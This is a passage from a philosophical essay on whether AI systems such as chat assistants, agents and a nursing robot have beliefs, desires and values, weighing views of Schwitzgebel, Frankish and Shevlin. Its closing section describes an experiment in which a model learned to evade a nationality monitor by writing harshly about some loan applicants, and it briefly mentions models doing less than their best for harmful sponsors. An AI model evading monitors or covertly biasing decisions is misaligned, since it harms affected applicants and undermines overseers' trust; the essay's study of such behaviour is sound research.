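Whether the robot believes the pills are in the drawer depends partly on whether the same state also guides its other behaviour. If the robot also tells a visitor that the pills are there and asks a nurse not to lock the drawer, a single state seems to guide several tasks. If it goes to the drawer every morning but names a different place whenever someone asks, a stored route would explain its behaviour better. Researchers who can examine the robot's network could also apply Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards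 to the state responsible.

When the robot in Schwitzgebel's story finds the drawer empty, it says the pills should be there, asks whether somebody moved them, and starts a search or calls for help. This is further evidence of belief, because the robot has discovered a mistake and changed what it says and does. Holding out an empty hand to the client would count against belief. A robot that could correct itself only when a nurse told it about the pills would be a less clear case, though the Weather Watchers example suggests a believer needn't be able to go and look.

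The search is also evidence of desire. The robot might try other drawers, ask the nurse, and stop when it learns that the client has already taken her pills. These actions all make sense if the robot is trying to get the client her medicine, and they have little else in common. If it opened the same drawer forty times, or kept searching after it learned she had taken her pills, we would have less reason to say it wanted her to have them.

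To test whether a preference persists, we can change things that shouldn't matter to it. If the robot would rather give a dose late than wake a sleeping client, it should make the same choice when we reword its instructions or reorder the options. It should choose differently if the doctor writes that the dose can't wait. A preference that passes this test is a better candidate for a lasting desire. It is evidence of valuing only if the robot also uses it to judge or resist its other inclinations, for instance by reporting that it woke someone unnecessarily, even though it could have finished its round sooner by not reporting it.

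Having something at stake is the hardest to test for, because people disagree about what it means. If it means having needs, we can ask whether the robot must do anything to keep itself going. If it means having feelings, we need evidence of consciousness, which the robot's behaviour may not provide. If it means commitment in Cantwell Smith's sense, we can see how the robot responds to a problem nobody prepared it for, such as a pill bottle with another client's name on it. The answers matter mainly for valuing, and also for desire if a pleasure-based theory of desire is true. They matter much less for belief.

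### When does a failure count?

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) considers a student who does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's. The tutor will suspect she has memorised the answers. Similarly, if a language model succeeds at a task but fails when researchers change a few details, we should be less confident that it has the ability it seemed to have.

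A failure can have other causes, however. Language models have often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model may receive the word in three pieces, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so it has no direct access to the letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a problem with perception. They also discuss an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of the injured boy, "That boy is my son." The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave this answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died in the crash. But many people make a similar mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. They reply "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's.

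In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) identify two mistakes that can make us underestimate models. "Auxiliary oversight" means overlooking something incidental that stops a model from showing an ability it has. "Mechanistic chauvinism" means dismissing the way a model does something just because people do it differently. They recommend studying models' internal mechanisms as well as their behaviour.

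If we could always excuse a failure, no experiment would count against the claim that a system has beliefs or desires. An excuse should therefore let us predict when the system will succeed. If a model miscounts the letters in a word because its input isn't split into letters, it should do better when we put spaces between them. If it still miscounts, we need another explanation, which may be that it can't count.

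### Five systems compared

In the table below, "disputed" means people disagree about what the evidence shows, and "unmeasured" means the experiments discussed earlier don't settle the matter. The chat assistant has no tools, and one that could search the web would be closer to the AI agent.

| System | Guides action across tasks (belief) | Seeks evidence and corrects itself (belief) | Varies its means to a goal (desire) | Preference persists when the prompt changes (desire; sometimes valuing) | Something at stake (valuing; desire on some theories) |
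|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, it has one task | No, it only reacts to temperature | No | Has no prompt | No |
| Base model | Disputed, since it only predicts text | No | No sign of a goal of its own | Unmeasured, and may belong to the text's author | No needs; otherwise disputed |
| Chat assistant | Partly, in hypothetical choices | No, it relies on the user | Disputed | Disputed, since some choices depend on how researchers ask | No needs; otherwise disputed |
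| AI agent on a long task | Yes within the task; unmeasured beyond it | Yes, for example by running tests | Yes | Unmeasured across unrelated tasks | No needs; otherwise disputed |
| Robot | Depends on its controller; largely unmeasured | Yes, if it can go and look | Yes, if it can change its plan | Unmeasured | Disputed |

Whether a chat assistant pursues goals is one of the hardest questions to settle. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac was married. It said Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then said that Balzac wasn't in Rome on his wedding day, and that a fan called Sally who wanted to see where he was married should go to Berdychiv. Frankish follows Dennett in treating successful prediction as the test of belief, and thinks we could have predicted these answers only by supposing that ChatGPT believed Balzac was married in Berdychiv.

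But Frankish doesn't think ChatGPT wanted to inform him. On Dennett's approach, we attribute to a system the desires it ought to have given its needs, and Frankish thinks a language model has no needs that informing people could satisfy. He credits it with only one basic desire, to play what he calls the "chat game", in which a player receives text from an unknown source and must reply cooperatively. He describes language models as "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning they have many beliefs but hardly any desires.

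A language model's lack of needs can't rule out other desires, because it doesn't need to play the chat game either. Frankish's better argument is that supposing further desires wouldn't help us predict anything. That may no longer be true, since an aversion to harm, for example, might help us predict when a model will do less than its best, as Zhou and Ackerman's models did for harmful sponsors. Frankish also says that we credit people with more desires because their speech is connected with so much else they do. An AI agent's words are connected with its other actions too, so by his own test it might have more desires than a chat assistant.

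It is just as hard to say whether an AI agent has anything at stake in a long task. An agent that repairs software doesn't need the software to work, and we have no agreed way to find out whether it feels anything. Commitment is easier to investigate. Researchers could hide an error in the agent's data that wouldn't affect its score but would harm people who relied on the result. If the agent investigated such errors in many unrelated tasks, even when this slowed it down, that would be some evidence that it cared about more than the score. Experiments alone can't settle the entry, though, because someone who thinks that valuing requires needs or feelings would still say that the agent valued nothing.

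### Is there a threshold?

Many entries in the table are partial, as we might expect if belief comes in degrees. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin distinguishes "deep" mental concepts, which apply only to things that work in a particular way inside, from "shallow" ones, which depend mostly on what a thing does. Mental imagery is fairly deep. Some people report having none but can still work out how an object would look when rotated, and we say they do this without imagery rather than with an unusual kind of it. Nausea is also deep, because it depends on particular bodily processes. Shevlin thinks belief and desire are relatively shallow, so a system that works very differently from a brain might still have them.

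Shevlin suggests that some language models are "minimal cognitive agents", with beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else. He would replace a single line between believers and everything else with several scales, such as how well a state responds to evidence, how widely the system uses it in reasoning, and how much feeling it involves. Human beliefs also vary on these scales. A political conviction may involve strong feelings and resist evidence, while a belief about where you left your glasses usually involves little feeling and changes easily with evidence. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, but they often don't work out what follows from this.

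These scales help answer the worry that if language models have beliefs, chess computers must have them too. A chess computer's states concern one game, while a language model can combine information about almost any subject. But the scales give us no way to weigh one difference against another. A chat assistant might respond to evidence better than a stubborn person but forget everything when the conversation ends, and we would still have to decide whether that was enough for belief.

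Schwitzgebel also rejects a sharp threshold. His dispositionalism is a form of "superficialism", which holds that brain structure or computing architecture makes no difference in itself to what someone believes. He compares belief to being an extravert. If Trina finds plaid dungarees hideous, she will refuse to wear them, wince when she sees them and think less of a friend's taste for buying them. Suppose Jordan has all the same dispositions but a very different brain, so we say he only "schmelieves" that they are hideous. We would soon want a word for what the two have in common, and we would use it for everyone whose brain we hadn't examined. Schwitzgebel thinks "believe" already is that word, or should be.

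Since dispositions to feel also count on Schwitzgebel's view, an unfeeling robot would be only a borderline believer, and he introduces the term "belief*" for what it could fully have. A language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it meets these conditions:

- it consistently says so when asked;
- it often says so when the fact is relevant to something else;
- it rarely denies the fact or claims not to know it;
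- it draws obvious conclusions from the fact when they matter to its answer;
- it keeps these dispositions unless it meets new evidence.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then worked through the sequence and answered cobalt. He concluded that language models had beliefs* about widely known facts, such as the capital of France, but not about matters on which their answers were this inconsistent. Newer models may answer the manganese question reliably, in which case their beliefs* extend further. Schwitzgebel doesn't think we can say exactly how reliable the answers must be, because that depends on what we want to use the ascription for.

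Grzankowski, Shevlin and colleagues propose "modest inflationism". They treat the widespread habit of attributing beliefs to language models as evidence about what "belief" means, though science or philosophy could still overturn that evidence. They think we can attribute a belief to a model if it satisfies some plausible, undemanding account of belief and we make clear that we mean belief in that sense. For example, they use "F-belief" for an internal state that has content and plays the causal role Fodor described. They think F-belief would be a genuine mental state, even though human belief may involve more.

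A system could have belief* without F-belief, since it could meet Schwitzgebel's conditions by working out the same answer from scratch each time. The consistent answers in Smolin and Wilder's experiment are therefore better evidence of belief* than of F-belief.

Modest inflationism depends on the claim that an F-belief is already mental, which a critic could reject. A follower of Stalnaker might say that it is only one ingredient of belief. Shevlin points out that people increasingly attribute minds to AI partly because developers have chosen to make assistants seem human, which weakens the appeal to everyday usage. If a company gives a program a friendly voice and people then say that it "wants" to help, we learn how the voice affects people, but not necessarily what "want" means.

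### Discovery or decision?

We sometimes discover that we have misapplied a word. Biologists have found, for example, that kelp doesn't belong to the same group as plants, though many people think of it as one. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that everyday usage still helps determine which group we mean by "plant". It makes more sense to choose the group that contains all green plants than a narrower one that leaves out much of what people call plants. Similarly, what people already call beliefs might guide researchers to a kind of state they could then look for in language models.

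But we may have a choice about which kind of state to look for. Shevlin gives the example of sight. Vertebrates detect light with one type of receptor, while some invertebrates use a type with the opposite electrical response. A biologist who wants to explain vertebrate vision will treat the vertebrate receptor as essential, while one who wants to explain vision in general will look for something both groups share. In the same way, a psychologist studying human belief may include the discomfort people feel when evidence goes against them, and someone comparing people with machines may leave it out. Neither has to be wrong, and each can then find out which systems have the kind of state they chose to study.

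The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought that asking whether a computer can think was no more interesting than asking whether a submarine can swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and we learn nothing from this about how either one moves. Shevlin largely accepts the comparison, but replies that we still have reason to care about everyday words. Someone who asks whether her AI companion understands her probably won't be satisfied with a technical report on how developers trained it.

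Schwitzgebel expects us to settle the matter by changing how we speak. He thinks we will find it useful to say that a nursing robot "believes", in a qualified sense, that the pills are in the drawer, but nobody will want to keep adding the qualification. Eventually people will just say that the robot believes it, and whether it really does will seem like a philosophical quibble.

A decision of this kind would change how we should argue, but not any of the facts about the robot. Someone who said that belief requires goals would be recommending a way of using the word, and we could ask what purpose that use would serve. A nurse who only wants to know which drawer the robot will open may be happy with a definition that doesn't mention goals or feelings. Someone deciding whether to confide in an AI companion may want "believes" to imply more. Schwitzgebel notes that if "belief" stopped implying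 anything about consciousness, people who still cared about consciousness would need other words for it.

### Saying too much and saying too little

People who disagree about what a word implies can easily mislead each other. Shevlin cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, in which about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious. Some users who thought they were talking to a conscious being later harmed themselves or others. Attributing a belief to an assistant doesn't imply that it is conscious, but a user may not notice the difference. Shevlin suggests that developers could let assistants talk about their beliefs and desires but should stop them from claiming emotions or bodily sensations, deeper states they probably lack.

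Researchers' own words can also mislead them. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, argue that even technical experts automatically attribute human traits to technology. They examined nearly 160,000 computer science abstracts, using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in place of words such as "the system". The share of abstracts with at least one sentence where a human pronoun fit better rose from 34 per cent in January 2023 to 40 per cent in December 2024. Among papers about language models, it rose from just over 40 per cent to 48 per cent. These figures measure how researchers write, and a researcher can write "the model thinks" without believing that it does.

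Ibrahim and Cheng are more concerned about the assumptions behind these words. Researchers who call a model "sycophantic" because it agrees with users too readily may try to fix this by telling it to be independent, as they would tell a person. They might do better to study which features of the conversation lead the model to agree, and how. Similarly, researchers who think of reasoning as something people do in words may get models to write out each step. Hao and colleagues instead feed a model's internal states back into it without turning them into words.

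These examples show that researchers have other options, but not how much human-centred language has held them back. Ibrahim and Cheng acknowledge that comparing models with people has also led to successes, including the practice of having models write out their reasoning. They want researchers to consider alternatives alongside such comparisons.

Refusing to use mental words also has drawbacks. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that we can explain anything a language model writes by saying that it predicts the next token, but this doesn't tell us what it will write. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives the example of a programmer who realises that a model "thinks" she is using one tool to manage her software when she is using another, so she names the right tool in her next prompt. If she had known only that the model was predicting tokens, she wouldn't have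 known what to correct.

Deception is also difficult to define without mentioning beliefs and goals. The same paper defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. A stick insect fools predators just by looking like a stick. An opossum plays dead when threatened, but may do so by instinct. A poker player bluffs because she expects her opponent to think she has a strong hand and fold. We can't explain how the poker player differs from the insect and the opossum without saying what she believes and wants.

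In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities. A monitoring program penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which influenced the decision without alerting the monitor. It may have planned this to evade the monitor, or training may simply have given it a habit of writing harshly about those applicants.

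Ibrahim and Cheng think researchers are too quick to attribute an intention to deceive. They suggest treating such behaviour as role play and examining how the training data and later training produced it. That could help developers remove the behaviour, but they would still want to know what the model would do if they improved the monitor. If the monitor began to penalise a harsh tone, a model with only a habit would keep triggering it until further training changed the habit. A model trying to evade the monitor might immediately switch to leaving out an applicant's strengths, if it could find out what the monitor now checked. A researcher who says the model wants to deceive the monitor should therefore be prepared to test whether it changes its method this way.
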